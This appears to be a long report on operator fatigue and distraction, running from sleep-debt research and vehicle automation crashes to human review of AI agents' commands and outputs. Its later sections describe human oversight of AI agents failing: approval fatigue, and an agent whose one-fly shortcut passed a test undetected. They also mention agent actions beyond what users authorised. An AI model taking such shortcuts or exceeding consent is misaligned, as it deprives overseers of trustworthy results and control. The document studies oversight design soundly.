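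A long sleep can hide a sleep debt without removing it. In one laboratory protocol, volunteers repeatedly slept for 10 hours and then stayed awake for almost 33. Each sleep restored their vigilance for the first several hours after waking, but as the sleep loss accumulated, their performance deteriorated faster during each waking period, especially at night. *Regular napping mitigates the onset of cognitive fatigue* reports a similar pattern in people who had built up a sleep debt during an ordinary week. On Friday, they reacted as quickly as well-rested people in the first ten minutes of testing, but significantly more slowly in the last ten. An operator could therefore pass a short alertness test at the start of a shift and still be unreliable by 04:00.

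### Comparing hours awake with alcohol

*Fatigue, alcohol and performance impairment* (Dawson and Reid, 1997) compared the effects of sleep loss with those of alcohol, which are more familiar to most people than a figure such as 20 lapses in ten minutes. Participants did a hand–eye tracking task while staying awake for 28 hours, and again on another occasion while drinking. After 17 hours awake, they performed as they did at a blood alcohol concentration of 0.05%, and after 24 hours, as they did at about 0.10%.

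Williamson and Feyer repeated the comparison in 2000 with more tests and more relevant participants. In a study sponsored by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau, 39 employees from the transport industry and the army stayed awake for 28 hours. The same people also took the tests after measured doses of alcohol that raised their blood alcohol to about 0.1% at most. The tests included simple reactions, tracking, memory, logical reasoning and a version of Mackworth's clock. After 17 to 19 hours awake, participants performed as badly as they did at 0.05% blood alcohol or worse, and their responses on some tests were up to 50% slower. Their performance later fell to the level measured at the highest dose.

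One weakness of the comparison is that it mixes time awake with time of day. According to *Fatigue*, an editorial in an occupational medicine journal, the participants had woken at about 06:00, so they reached 17 to 19 hours awake between 23:00 and 01:00, when their body clocks were already making them sleepy. Someone who woke at 22:00 and reached 17 hours awake at 15:00 the next day might do better. The claim that 17 hours awake equals 0.05% therefore describes people who got up early and stayed up late.

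Falleti, Maruff and colleagues (2003), in *Qualitative similarities in cognitive impairment associated with 24 h of sustained wakefulness*, raise two problems with the earlier studies. People improve at these tests with practice, which can hide some of the impairment, and the size of the alcohol equivalent depends on the statistic used to measure change. Falleti and colleagues used repeated baseline sessions to control for practice and expressed the impairments from sleep loss and alcohol as standardised effect sizes.

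Equal test scores also do not imply equal accident risk. Soon's *Is 17 Hours Awake Really Like Being Legally Drunk?* calls the assumption that they do the most common misreading of the research. Alcohol affects judgement and willingness to take risks as well as reaction time, while a sleepy person may respond almost normally for minutes and then miss something completely. Averaging results over a test session can make the two impairments look alike. An operator may have only a few seconds to catch a failure, so an occasional complete lapse could matter more than responding slightly more slowly every time.

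### Fatigue-prediction software

Employers can use fatigue-prediction software to estimate how alert people will be from their work schedules, since they cannot give everyone a reaction-time test every two hours. Skeldon and Dijk note that all current models for managing fatigue risk are based, to some extent, on sleep pressure and the daily rhythm.

One of the best-known examples is SAFTE-FAST, which combines a mathematical model called SAFTE (Sleep, Activity, Fatigue, and Task Effectiveness) with FAST, a scheduling tool that the US Air Force developed around it in 2000 and 2001. The user enters periods of work and sleep. The model then uses a daily rhythm, a running balance of sleep gained and lost, and sleep inertia to predict "effectiveness" from 0 to 100% at each point in the schedule. Planners normally aim for at least 90%. Without sleep records, the software estimates sleep from the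 gaps between shifts. FAST can also express its predictions as a blood alcohol equivalent, but these figures share the weaknesses of that comparison.

The US Federal Railroad Administration sponsored a large test of the model, published in 2006. Researchers collected the work histories of train crews for the 30 days before 400 accidents caused by human factors and 1,000 accidents with other causes, such as equipment failure. The data, from five freight railways, covered more than a million half-hour periods of work. The researchers used the model to score the crews' effectiveness from their schedules alone, then checked whether accidents were more common when scores were low.

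Human-factors accidents became more likely as predicted effectiveness fell below 90, and at scores of 50 or less they were 65% more likely than chance. The correlation between effectiveness and risk was −0.93. Other accidents showed no such relationship, which is good evidence that the model was measuring fatigue rather than just busier or more dangerous hours. Human-factors accidents at scores below 77 also cost about two and a half times as much as those at scores above 90.

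The correlation of −0.93 describes how accident rates change across levels of effectiveness, not how well the software can identify a crew that is about to crash. Accidents are so rare that even with a 65% higher risk, nearly every crew with a very low score finishes its shift safely. The model also assumes typical sleep during time off, so an operator with a newborn baby or a second job gets the same score as a colleague on the same roster who slept well.

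Even with exact data on each person's sleep, the model would still predict the response of an average person. In a University of Pennsylvania experiment, 21 healthy adults each went without sleep for 36 hours on three occasions. Before each of two of these sessions, they spent 12 hours a night in bed for a week. People differed greatly in how badly they coped, but each person's results were similar in those two sessions. Stable differences between people explained about two-thirds of the variation in lapses. These differences were substantial even compared with the effect of cutting sleep by about four hours a night for a week. The people who felt worst did not necessarily perform worst, so operators cannot reliably judge their own vulnerability to sleep loss.

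The limit of 15.84 waking hours from the 2003 experiment also varies between people. Soon reports a standard deviation of 3.58 hours. If the limits follow a normal distribution, about one person in six would start to accumulate impairment after less than 12.3 hours awake, before many people get home from an ordinary day shift. The estimate of the spread is uncertain because the groups were small. But it illustrates why software of this kind is useful for comparing two rosters and cannot certify that a particular operator is fit to work.

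### Accident risk by shift length, consecutive nights and breaks

These effects also appear in workplace accident records. In the early 2000s, Simon Folkard and colleagues pooled studies of injuries and accidents in jobs where the work was much the same on every shift. Risk was about 30% higher on night shifts than on morning shifts. When people worked several nights in a row, risk was about 6% higher on the second night than on the first, 17% higher on the third and 36% higher on the fourth. Twelve-hour shifts had roughly 28% more risk than eight-hour shifts. Fischer and colleagues updated the estimates in a 2017 meta-analysis. They found that risk was about 36% higher on night shifts and that it climbs considerably after the ninth hour at work.

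The basic two-process model also does not predict the rise in risk over consecutive nights. Suppose the operator in the table sleeps from 08:00 to 13:00 after the first night and then works the same shift again. Sleep pressure at the end of the second night is 0.70, slightly less than the 0.74 at the end of the first, because the operator has been awake for 17 hours instead of 23. If risk rises anyway, the likely reason is the kind of accumulated sleep loss that Van Dongen and colleagues measured.

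Breaks appear to reduce risk, at least for a while. In 2003 Tucker, Folkard and Macdonald examined injuries at an engineering plant where people worked about two hours between breaks. Injuries were about twice as common in the last half hour before a break as in the first half hour after one. This resembles Mackworth's finding that a half-hour break restored his observers' detection rate, although the plant's workers did physical work.

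These increases are much smaller than the fivefold difference between the rested and the degraded operator in the illustrative table near the start, partly because many accidents could not have been prevented by a more alert worker. The night-shift figure is also an average over people who slept well and people who barely slept, so the increase for a very sleepy operator could be larger. Nearly all of this evidence concerns injuries in industry, health care and similar work. Injury registers usually don't record an operator missing an AI system's mistake, so the percentages are only a rough guide to supervisory errors.

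### Operators of automated shuttles

*Exploring the operator experience in automated shuttles* (Ahlström, Weidel et al., 2025) examines the work of operators who supervise small driverless buses in Linköping, Sweden. The buses run at about 13 km/h on a 3.7-kilometre route through a university campus and a suburb. An operator on board each bus monitors it and takes over when necessary. All eight operators took part in the study.

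For two months in 2023, the operators wore wrist trackers and rated their sleepiness before and after each shift on the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, which runs from 1 (extremely alert) to 9 (fighting sleep). They slept for less than six hours before 27% of shifts, but only about 1% of the ratings reached 7, the study's threshold for sleepiness. A fatigue model based on recorded sleep, time of day and time on task predicted sleepiness above that level at some point in 4% of shifts.

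Ahlström and colleagues interpret the low ratings to mean that the operators were generally well rested. They cite research showing that people judge their own sleepiness well, but say the mismatch with the short nights needs further investigation. Their interpretation calls for caution because participants' ratings in the 2003 experiment levelled off while their lapses kept increasing. But wrist trackers measure sleep imperfectly, and an occasional short night is different from 14 in a row. Ahlström and colleagues did not include a reaction-time test, which could have settled the question.

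In 2021, a separate part of the study recorded where the operators looked during the first and last hour of one afternoon shift. The researchers had defined in advance which directions an operator needed to check at places such as junctions and bus stops. Operators failed to look behind them 58% of the times they should have, to the right 38% and to the left 21%. Their sleepiness ratings rose by about one point over 50 minutes of driving, and their blinks became longer. But they distributed their glances in almost the same way in both hours, so growing tiredness during the shift does not explain what they missed. Trust in the shuttle is a more likely cause, and operators may also have used peripheral vision, which eye-tracking glasses cannot detect. Because the researchers collected the sleep and glance data two years apart, they could not check whether operators looked around less after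 short nights.

The researchers call their results a best-case scenario because the employer had picked the eight operators for their good health and dedication, allowed them short breaks when needed and managed fatigue well. London bus drivers, by contrast, were more likely to be sleepy at work when they had less than 11 hours between shifts or worked six or more days in a row.

### The Texas City refinery explosion

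The schedules at BP's Texas City refinery were much harsher. On 23 March 2005, operators restarting a unit after maintenance pumped liquid into a distillation tower for more than three hours without letting any out. The tower overfilled, flammable liquid escaped through a vent stack, and the resulting explosion killed 15 people and injured 180.

The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents, found that the unit's operators had worked 12-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row. The lead operator on the night shift had worked 33 consecutive days, and one on the day shift had worked 37. The operator at the control board on the day of the accident had been sleeping five to six hours a night. No laboratory study described here has restricted people's sleep for that long, and after two weeks Van Dongen's 6-hour group was already as impaired as people who had missed a night's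 sleep.

Investigators can measure alcohol after an accident but, as the editorial *Fatigue* points out, they have to infer fatigue from the person's schedule, hours awake, the time of day and how the accident happened. The Chemical Safety Board thought that fatigue had probably made the operators slower to recognise what was wrong and more likely to fixate on the tower's pressure while its level rose. But the level gauge also misled them by showing the liquid falling when it was rising, and a separate high-level alarm failed to sound. A rested operator would have seen the same false reading, though they might have been more likely to ask where three hours' worth of liquid had gone.

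## Distraction and interruption

A rested operator can still miss a failure if their attention is on something else. They may be looking at a phone, thinking about dinner while facing the road, or answering a colleague halfway through a procedure. These distractions differ in what they cause the operator to miss and how quickly the operator can recover.

### Lost sight, lost thought and lost place

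An operator who looks away misses whatever happens in the meantime. At 75 mph, a car travels about 67 metres during a two-second look at a screen. When the driver looks back, it takes longer to see how something ahead is moving than to see that it is there. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) explains that drivers rely heavily on *looming*, the growth of an object's image as they approach it. At that speed, a stationary car 100 metres ahead looks only about 7% wider after 0.2 seconds, but three times as wide after two seconds. A driver who glances at the road very briefly may therefore see a car ahead without realising that it has stopped.

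Acting takes additional time. In Tempe, the operator began to steer about one second after she looked up and braked about 0.7 seconds after that. This is a single case, and she was responding to an obvious emergency directly in front of her.

When people's minds wander, they stop paying attention without moving their eyes. *Underload on the Road* (2021), a review from Tufts University, explains that the scene still reaches the driver's eyes, but the driver has fewer mental resources to interpret it. Nothing obvious marks the moment when attention returns, so the driver may not realise that they missed anything.

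According to the review, drivers report more mind-wandering after partially automated driving than after manual driving. Much of this evidence comes from questionnaires completed after the drive, which depend on memory and cannot show when a driver's mind wandered or how long the driver took to refocus. Only six of the 20 papers the review compares discuss mind-wandering as a possible cause of their results.

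An interruption during a procedure causes a different problem, because the operator can lose their place. Suppose someone restarting a chemical unit opens one valve, takes a phone call and returns to the panel. The panel may not show which step came last, so the operator could skip the next step or repeat the previous one. A ticked checklist lets them find their place almost immediately. Without one, they have to work it out from the state of the plant, which may take much longer. They may also resume quickly and confidently at the wrong step, so a short delay before resuming does not prove that they found the right one.

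This helps explain why a phone call could restore detection in Mackworth's clock experiment but might be dangerous during a plant restart. Mackworth's observers were waiting for a signal and had no sequence of steps to remember.

### The Tempe crash in detail

The Tempe operator's distraction was mainly visual. According to the NTSB, she looked down 23 times in roughly the three minutes before the crash. Seven of these glances lasted at least three seconds, and the longest lasted 6.9 seconds. She told investigators she had been using the tablet on which operators logged unusual events, but its records showed no input from her in the 19 minutes before the crash.

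Her final look down began just before the car's radar detected the pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Automation | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not detected the pedestrian | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Radar detects her and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Lidar, a laser sensor, registers an unknown, stationary object | Looking down |
| 3.9 | Classifies her as a vehicle travelling along the next lane | Looking down |
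| 2.6 | Classifies her as a stationary bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Registers an unknown object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision with a bicycle and starts a one-second delay before any hard braking | Looking down |
| About 1 | Delay continues | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
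| 0.02 | Disengages when she takes the wheel | Steers left |
| 0.7 after impact | Off | Brakes |

Each time Uber's software reclassified the pedestrian, it discarded the record of where she had been and treated her as a new object, often a stationary one. A driver who repeatedly glances away similarly loses track of the movement that shows where something is going. The software also had no provision for people crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them.

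Uber had added the one-second delay because it feared that false detections would cause violent, unnecessary braking. The delay applied whenever avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² (about 0.7 g). If the software calculated after the delay that its maximum permitted braking could not prevent the collision, it would only slow the car gradually, rather than brake hard to make the impact less severe.

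The operator could respond to an alarm when she had enough time. About 19 minutes before the crash, the car warned her that the automation was switching off, and she took control three seconds later. That was a routine handover, so she might have reacted faster in an emergency, but no one could respond in 0.2 seconds.

The car was leaving a curve when the radar first detected the pedestrian, and even an attentive driver might not have noticed her then. Once the car reached the straight, 3.9 seconds before impact, she was within a driver's normal field of view. The NTSB calculated that a driver who braked fully within the next 1.9 seconds could have stopped in time. It also found that drug impairment may have influenced the pedestrian's decision to cross there.

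Uber had removed other protections that might have made up for the operator's inattention. The car, a Volvo XC90, had its own collision warning and automatic braking, but Uber switched these off whenever its software was driving because the Volvo and Uber radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no mechanism for prioritising conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. Its standard system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Its warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but a British research centre also tested a standard XC90 on a track, using a dummy with a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed substantially before hitting it.

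After the tablet made logging easier, Uber moved from two operators to one, which let it put more cars on the road. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company caught 18 operators using their phones, dismissed nine and retrained the rest. But supervisors usually checked the recordings only after someone reported a problem. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings, and she had received an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017. Uber had no safety division or formal safety plan.

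When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put a second operator back in the car. It also made changes that did not depend on anyone paying attention. It left Volvo's braking system on and no longer delayed emergency braking. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, its newer software identified the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time.

### The BlueCruise crashes

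BlueCruise, Ford's level 2 system, lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain mapped highways but requires them to keep watching the road. In early 2024, two Mustang Mach-Es using BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles at more than 70 mph with no braking by the drivers or the cars, and three people were killed.

In San Antonio, Texas, the driver was following navigation directions to a charging station. In the last five seconds before the crash, he repeatedly looked at the central screen for 1 to 1.6 seconds at a time and looked at the road three times, for at most 0.4 seconds in total. The stopped car had been in a clear line of sight for about 1,300 feet, or nearly 12 seconds at his speed. A driver ahead of him, who was driving manually, had seen it and changed lanes.

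BlueCruise was monitoring his gaze, but it issued an alert only after he had looked away for five seconds without a break, and a 0.2-second glance at the road restarted the count. It alerted him 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. The stopped car was already in view at the second alert, but he was soon looking mostly at the screen again. In the final five seconds, the system still rated him as attentive, with medium to high confidence, so it gave no warning. An alert can bring a driver's eyes back to the road without keeping them there long enough for the driver to understand the scene. He later told Ford that he had "definitely" been paying attention to the road.

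The driver was also the main protection against this hazard. Ford designed the cruise control so that above 65 mph it would not slow for vehicles its sensors had never detected moving, because it might mistake signs or bridges for stopped cars. Ford also told investigators that it would not expect that generation of automatic emergency braking to work reliably at high speed in the dark when the car ahead was stationary. The owner's manual contained general warnings but did not specifically describe the cruise control's limitation. Drivers who had seen the system slow for moving traffic many times could reasonably have expected it to slow for a stopped car too.

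The Philadelphia crash, eight days later, is weaker evidence about distraction alone because the driver had also been drinking. A hospital test about three and a half hours after the crash still found a high level of alcohol. She was travelling at 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone at 3:16 a.m. The NTSB concluded that she was probably also using her phone, although it could not examine the device. It found that BlueCruise could not tell whether a driver was looking at the road or at a phone held in the same line of sight. Gaze direction alone is therefore a poor measure of attention, especially since drivers' minds can also wander while they look at the road.

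The NTSB attributed the inattention in both crashes partly to overreliance on the automation. Two crashes cannot show how often BlueCruise drivers are inattentive, or whether the same people would have been more careful driving manually. But the San Antonio data show how a driver can miss a hazard through a series of short glances away from the road, none of which would count as prolonged distraction. The NTSB recommended that Ford detect short distractions that accumulate and that regulators require better driver monitoring.

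Ford emphasised that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", the television station KTVZ reported. That is consistent with the NTSB's criticism, which was about how Ford had designed the system. The journalist David Shepardson reported that Ford promised to seriously consider the recommendations, and that the US road safety regulator had three pending investigations into BlueCruise.

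### Fast takeovers and good decisions

Researchers usually judge how well drivers of level 3 cars resume control by *takeover time*, the interval between the car's request and the driver's first response. *It's Out of Our Hands Now!*, by Jarosch, Kuhnt and colleagues, defined that response as pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of the way or turning the wheel more than two degrees.

A driver can meet this definition without understanding the situation. Someone who brakes hard at once has a very short takeover time, even if a lorry is close behind and changing lanes would have been safer. The required action also matters, because a failure in a bend may require only steering, while a crash ahead requires a choice between braking and changing lanes, which depends on the traffic behind. A driver who spends another half second checking the mirror has a longer takeover time but may make a better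 decision.

Urgency also complicates the comparison. A driver two seconds from a collision must act within that time or crash, so a short takeover time may reflect the deadline more than the driver's readiness. A driver holding a phone may have to put it down before taking the wheel. A mounted tablet avoids that step but can still keep the driver's eyes off the road.

The Philadelphia crash also shows that a quick response may solve only the immediate problem. Shortly before the Ford arrived, another driver swerved around the same two stationary cars, but lost control and hit the roadside barriers. She was unhurt, and with little time she may have had no better option. Her response would have counted as a success in a study that timed only the first steering movement.

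An operator who takes control can also lose the automation's help. In Uber's test car, steering immediately switched off the self-driving software and ended any slowdown it had begun, so the operator had to brake as well as steer. This made little difference in the Tempe crash, where only 0.02 seconds remained before impact, but with more time, an operator who steered without braking could cancel a useful response.

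### A second task as a remedy for boredom

If boredom causes operators to disengage, giving them something moderately interesting to do might keep them ready. Jarosch and colleagues tested this with 56 BMW employees, mostly men, who each took two trips of about 30 minutes in a simulated level 3 car. On one trip, they watched letters on a tablet, each displayed for 10 to 15 seconds, and touched the screen whenever a lower-case "p" appeared. On the other, they answered multiple-choice quiz questions on the same tablet. After 25 minutes, they had to take over because of an accident in their lane or a sensor failure in a bend.

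People became sleepier during the letter task, as measured by their own ratings and how long their eyes were closed. Their sleepiness ratings did not change significantly during the quiz, but the quiz did not make them take over faster.

| Situation | Takeover time after letter task | Takeover time after quiz |
|---|---|---|
| Accident in the lane | 2.65 seconds | 3.14 seconds |
| Sensor failure in a bend | 2.47 seconds | 2.31 seconds |

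Neither difference was statistically significant, and steering and braking did not differ reliably. There was one crash after each task. These results do not show that the tasks were equally safe, because each average comes from about 28 people whose times varied widely. A rough calculation from these figures suggests that, in the accident scenario, the quiz's true effect on response time could be anywhere from 0.4 seconds faster to 1.4 seconds slower. At the simulated speed of about 120 km/h, a car travels more than 45 metres in 1.4 seconds.

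Jarosch and colleagues suggest that longer trips might reveal an effect of fatigue on takeover. Another limitation is that both tasks used a tablet in the centre console, so the study did not compare the quiz with watching the road. The quiz might have kept people more alert but made them slower to understand the traffic. These effects could have cancelled out, and the experiment cannot separate them.

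In Mishler and Chen's experiment, where people did have to watch the road, general knowledge questions helped but questions about the road scene did not. The San Antonio driver, by contrast, was using a navigation screen, which was relevant to his journey and may have kept him awake but repeatedly took his eyes off the road. An occasional spoken question that the driver can ignore is a more promising remedy than a quiz on a screen. Neither experiment tested a whole shift, and even a useful question might become tedious after several hundred repetitions.

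Uber's event logging was a small second task of this kind, although its purpose was to collect data. It gave the operator too little to do to relieve monotony, and she had to look away from the road to do the logging. Remote agents who only answer requests, and are not responsible for watching the vehicles in between, could do a quiz while waiting and put it aside when a request arrives. They would still need time to understand the scene before answering, and their employer would need to ensure that they did not rush the request to get back to the quiz.

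## Fatigue from reviewing many alarms and AI decisions

Some remote agents have few requests to answer, but other operators have too many. A nurse may hear alarms throughout a shift, and a programmer may approve hundreds of an AI agent's commands in a day. Almost all of these alarms and commands turn out to be harmless, and reviewers gradually stop examining them. People call this *alarm fatigue* when it involves alarms and *approval fatigue* when it involves programmers approving commands.

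Tiredness is only one of several reasons why someone might approve a request without reading it. *Mental fatigue* comes from the effort of making one judgement after another. *Habituation* is a weakening response to a signal that keeps recurring without consequences, and it happens even to people who are wide awake. *Automation complacency* comes from trust in a system that has usually been right. Under *time pressure*, even an alert and suspicious reviewer skips checks because the queue is too long.

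These causes call for different remedies, and an employer could look for the following signs to tell them apart.

| Cause | Observation that points to it |
|---|---|
| Mental fatigue | Review improves after a rest, and before the rest the reviewer also does worse on an unrelated attention test |
| Habituation | Review improves as soon as the prompt looks or sounds different, without any rest |
| Automation complacency | Review improves after the reviewer sees the system make a mistake, but not after a good night's sleep |
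| Time pressure | Review is poor from the first item and improves when the reviewer has more time for each one |

No single sign is conclusive, because an unfamiliar prompt might also rouse a tired person for a few minutes. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes another influence, called anchoring, which makes people more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. Programmers who approve commands always see the agent's choice first, so anchoring can affect the first request of the day as much as the last.

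### One dangerous request in 200

If 1 in 200 requests is dangerous, a reviewer who approves everything makes the right decision 99.5% of the time. In a day of 200 requests, there is a 37% chance that none is dangerous, so even a perfect reviewer will often go the whole day without finding one to reject.

In the signal detection example near the start, an operator became more reluctant to act but no worse at telling cases apart. The results for 10,000 requests, 50 of them dangerous, would be as follows.

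| | Cautious reviewer (90% hits, 10% false alarms) | Reluctant reviewer (70% hits, 2% false alarms) |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests stopped | 45 | 35 |
| Dangerous requests approved | 5 | 15 |
| Harmless requests stopped | 995 | 199 |
| Share of stops that were justified | 4% | 15% |

The cautious reviewer stops 22 harmless requests for every dangerous one. If 1 request in 10 were dangerous, a reviewer with the same habits would be right about half the times they stopped a request. The rarity of dangerous requests is enough to make careful review look like needless obstruction.

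When reviewers become more reluctant to interrupt, they avoid almost 800 interruptions but let through ten more dangerous requests. That trade-off is good if a dangerous request does less harm than 80 interruptions, but terrible if it could delete a company's customer database. Because reviewers experience the interruptions every day and may never see the harm, they tend to learn to approve more.

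### Hospital alarms and radiology

In The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*, Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, explains the problem with an example from emergency rooms. On the first day, a new nurse responds to every alarm. After weeks of false alarms without consequences, nurses become less disciplined about responding, and eventually someone misses a real emergency. The example is an illustration, not a measurement. If it is accurate, it describes habituation or complacency more than tiredness, because the change builds up over weeks even though nurses sleep between shifts.

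Radiologists, who interpret medical scans, also review long series of cases. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) cites a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after interpreting 162 cases in one day, when 50 is typical. An eight-hour day would allow about three minutes per case for 162 cases, compared with almost ten for 50. The radiologist may have been exhausted, rushed or both, and one misdiagnosis cannot show how much either raises the error rate.

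Researchers could isolate the effect of fatigue by giving the same radiologists similar scans early and late in a shift, with the same time to read each scan. Repeating the test with an AI system's suggestions on the screen would show whether tired radiologists accept more of its mistakes.

### Approving an agent's commands

Anthropic measured approval fatigue more directly in a coding study with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study was about.

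The command was stopped by 143 testers, or 13.6%. The share who stopped it fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, so the human error probability rose from about 0.83 to 0.95. If 50 of 10,000 requests were dangerous, reviewers would stop eight or nine of them at the early rate and two or three at the late rate.

The decline could come from mental fatigue, habituation or both. But most testers missed the command even early in the session, before they had seen many prompts. They were not working on their own code and had little to lose, and some may have brought a habit of quick approval from their everyday work. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Anthropic does not report whether it randomly assigned testers to see the command early or late. If it did not, the late group may have included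 more people who approve quickly, because they may get through more prompts.

Anthropic's usage data suggest that tiredness does not fully explain why users approve nearly all permission prompts. Users reject only 3% of these prompts but 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, and a tired user would presumably approve plans without much scrutiny too. Plans probably come up less often and involve choices that users care about. But users may reject a plan as a matter of taste, so the higher rate does not prove that they are better at spotting danger in plans.

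Many users also avoid the prompts. According to Anthropic, 62% have used the mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in that mode. The approval rate does not cover commands that run without a prompt.

Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the planted commands. The testers stopped only six of the 116 it missed, so combining the two would have raised the total to 89.6%. These commands were designed to be dangerous and were easy to recognise as such. In an earlier Anthropic test, the automatic check missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorised. Anthropic published the tester study in support of its new default, but still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

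### When checking takes longer than approving

Checking all of an agent's work on a task can take much longer than reading a single command. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, describes a system of five AI agents that were asked to find which two US cities where presidents were born lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words, which take half an hour to read at 240 words a minute. Anyone responsible for dozens of such tasks a day must skip most of the record, even if they are well rested.

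Passi and Singh did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests how well AI agents perform routine research tasks. One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent used one fly to represent the whole group instead of calculating each fly's average speed and then averaging across the group. The result happened to be close enough to the correct answer to pass the test, and the team discovered the shortcut only when it examined the agent's steps. A reviewer who checks only final answers could approve many results like this and come to trust the agent more each time.

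For this reason, Passi and Singh argue that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one. They want designers to add deliberate friction, meaning points where the user can inspect, question or stop the work before small mistakes grow. They also recommend showing a few informative cues instead of everything the agent does. In the laboratory, the lead researcher checked one analysis by plotting the positions of a fly's front legs, which should alternate as it walks. If the plot doesn't show them alternating, something has already gone wrong. The check takes seconds, but it would not reveal another error he described, in which every label shifts by one video frame and the plot still looks plausible.

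The fieldwork explains how review can fail, but not how often, and it did not measure anyone's fatigue. Mitchell and colleagues, who include Passi, argue that long use of AI also erodes the skills that review requires, much as Bainbridge argued about manual control. They recommend rotating reviewers, which should help with mental fatigue, but a replacement who trusts the agent just as much or faces the same queue may do no better. They also warn that poor oversight could reinforce itself, because developers train models on human feedback.

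### The "brain fry" survey

*When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Boston Consulting Group survey of 1,488 workers at large US companies. It defines brain fry as mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI beyond one's cognitive capacity. Among the workers who used AI, 14% said they had experienced it, according to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026).

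According to Search Engine Journal's *Marketers Report Highest Rates Of AI 'Brain Fry,' Report Finds*, workers whose AI tools needed a lot of direct monitoring reported more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload. Workers with brain fry scored 11% higher than other workers on minor errors and 39% higher on major ones. Workers who used AI to replace routine tasks had 15% lower burnout scores, but not less mental fatigue.

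The workers reported these errors themselves, and their questionnaire scores do not measure how many mistakes they made. People who feel drained may also remember more mistakes or rate their tools as more demanding. Asking whether something has *ever* happened does not show how common it is on a normal working day. The survey also cannot show that oversight caused the fatigue, because the heaviest users included many high performers, who may have had more work anyway.

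BCG is a consultancy that advises companies on adopting AI, so it has a commercial interest in a problem that better management could solve. The researchers published the results in Harvard Business Review, a management magazine. Bedard herself described them as an "early warning sign" in CBS News' *Is AI productivity prompting burnout?*

The CBS report also quotes a consultant who runs several AI tasks in different windows. One may take five seconds, another 50 seconds and another five minutes, so he is constantly waiting and switching between them. His exhaustion may therefore come partly from interruption. A reviewer who returns to a half-read result can lose their place, just as a plant operator can.

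*AI reshapes jobs while increasing mental demands* (Malinga, 2026) describes a later BCG survey of 11,749 white-collar employees in 14 countries. It reports that AI improved people's experience of work but made their jobs more mentally demanding. If so, an employer cannot assume that reviewers who like their jobs have a manageable mental load.

### Amazon's position and the case for frequent review

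Brandwine argues that people who repeatedly approve an agent's actions do a good job at first, then an acceptable one, and "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". Amazon instead limits what an agent can do. Fixed rules prohibit destructive actions, each agent has a maximum set of permissions, and the system narrows these for each task. Logs identify both the agent and the person it is acting for, and whoever deployed the agent remains responsible for what it does. Clubic's *Pourquoi Amazon ne veut plus d'humains pour surveiller certaines IA* makes clear that he objects to rapid approvals, not to all human supervision. His claim fits Anthropic's results, but The Next Web reports no error rates from Amazon to support it.

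In March 2026, after a series of outages, Amazon's retail business began requiring junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes, according to Futurism's *Amazon Admits Extensive AI Use Is Wreaking Havoc on Its Core Business*, which cites the Financial Times. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* adds that Amazon attributed only one incident directly to AI tools. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an agent had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

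The two policies are compatible because judging a finished change is different from approving commands several times a minute. But senior engineers can develop approval fatigue too, especially if their colleagues use AI to produce changes faster than the senior engineers can read them.

There are good reasons to ask people often. Passi and Singh point out that an agent's early mistake can affect every later step, and that the damage may be expensive or irreversible by the time anyone checks the final result. Users also know what they meant. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined from its 52 real actions, the automatic check detected the danger but wrongly classified the user as having consented. A user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history, and asking is the surest way to find out.

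Even a poor reviewer can be worth having if there is no other protection. Stopping one dangerous command in seven is better than stopping none, provided that nobody relaxes other safeguards because a person is checking. Uber partly relaxed a safeguard in this way when it delayed hard braking.

The arguments for asking a reviewer to approve an action are strongest when the action is hard to undo or depends on what the user wants. They do not support asking about every routine command, because each harmless prompt can make the reviewer less likely to read the next one.

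### Fatigue-aware deferral

Another option is *learning to defer*, in which a model handles some cases itself and passes the rest to a human expert. Zhang and colleagues note that existing methods assume the expert is equally accurate all day. Their method, FALCON, accounts for how many cases the expert has already handled.

It starts with a performance curve. If *n* is the number of cases the person has reviewed in the session, accuracy first rises as they warm up and then falls as they tire:

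*warming up: accuracy = start + (peak − start) · (n/p)²*

*tiring: accuracy = floor + (peak − floor) / (1 + e^(k(n − m)))*

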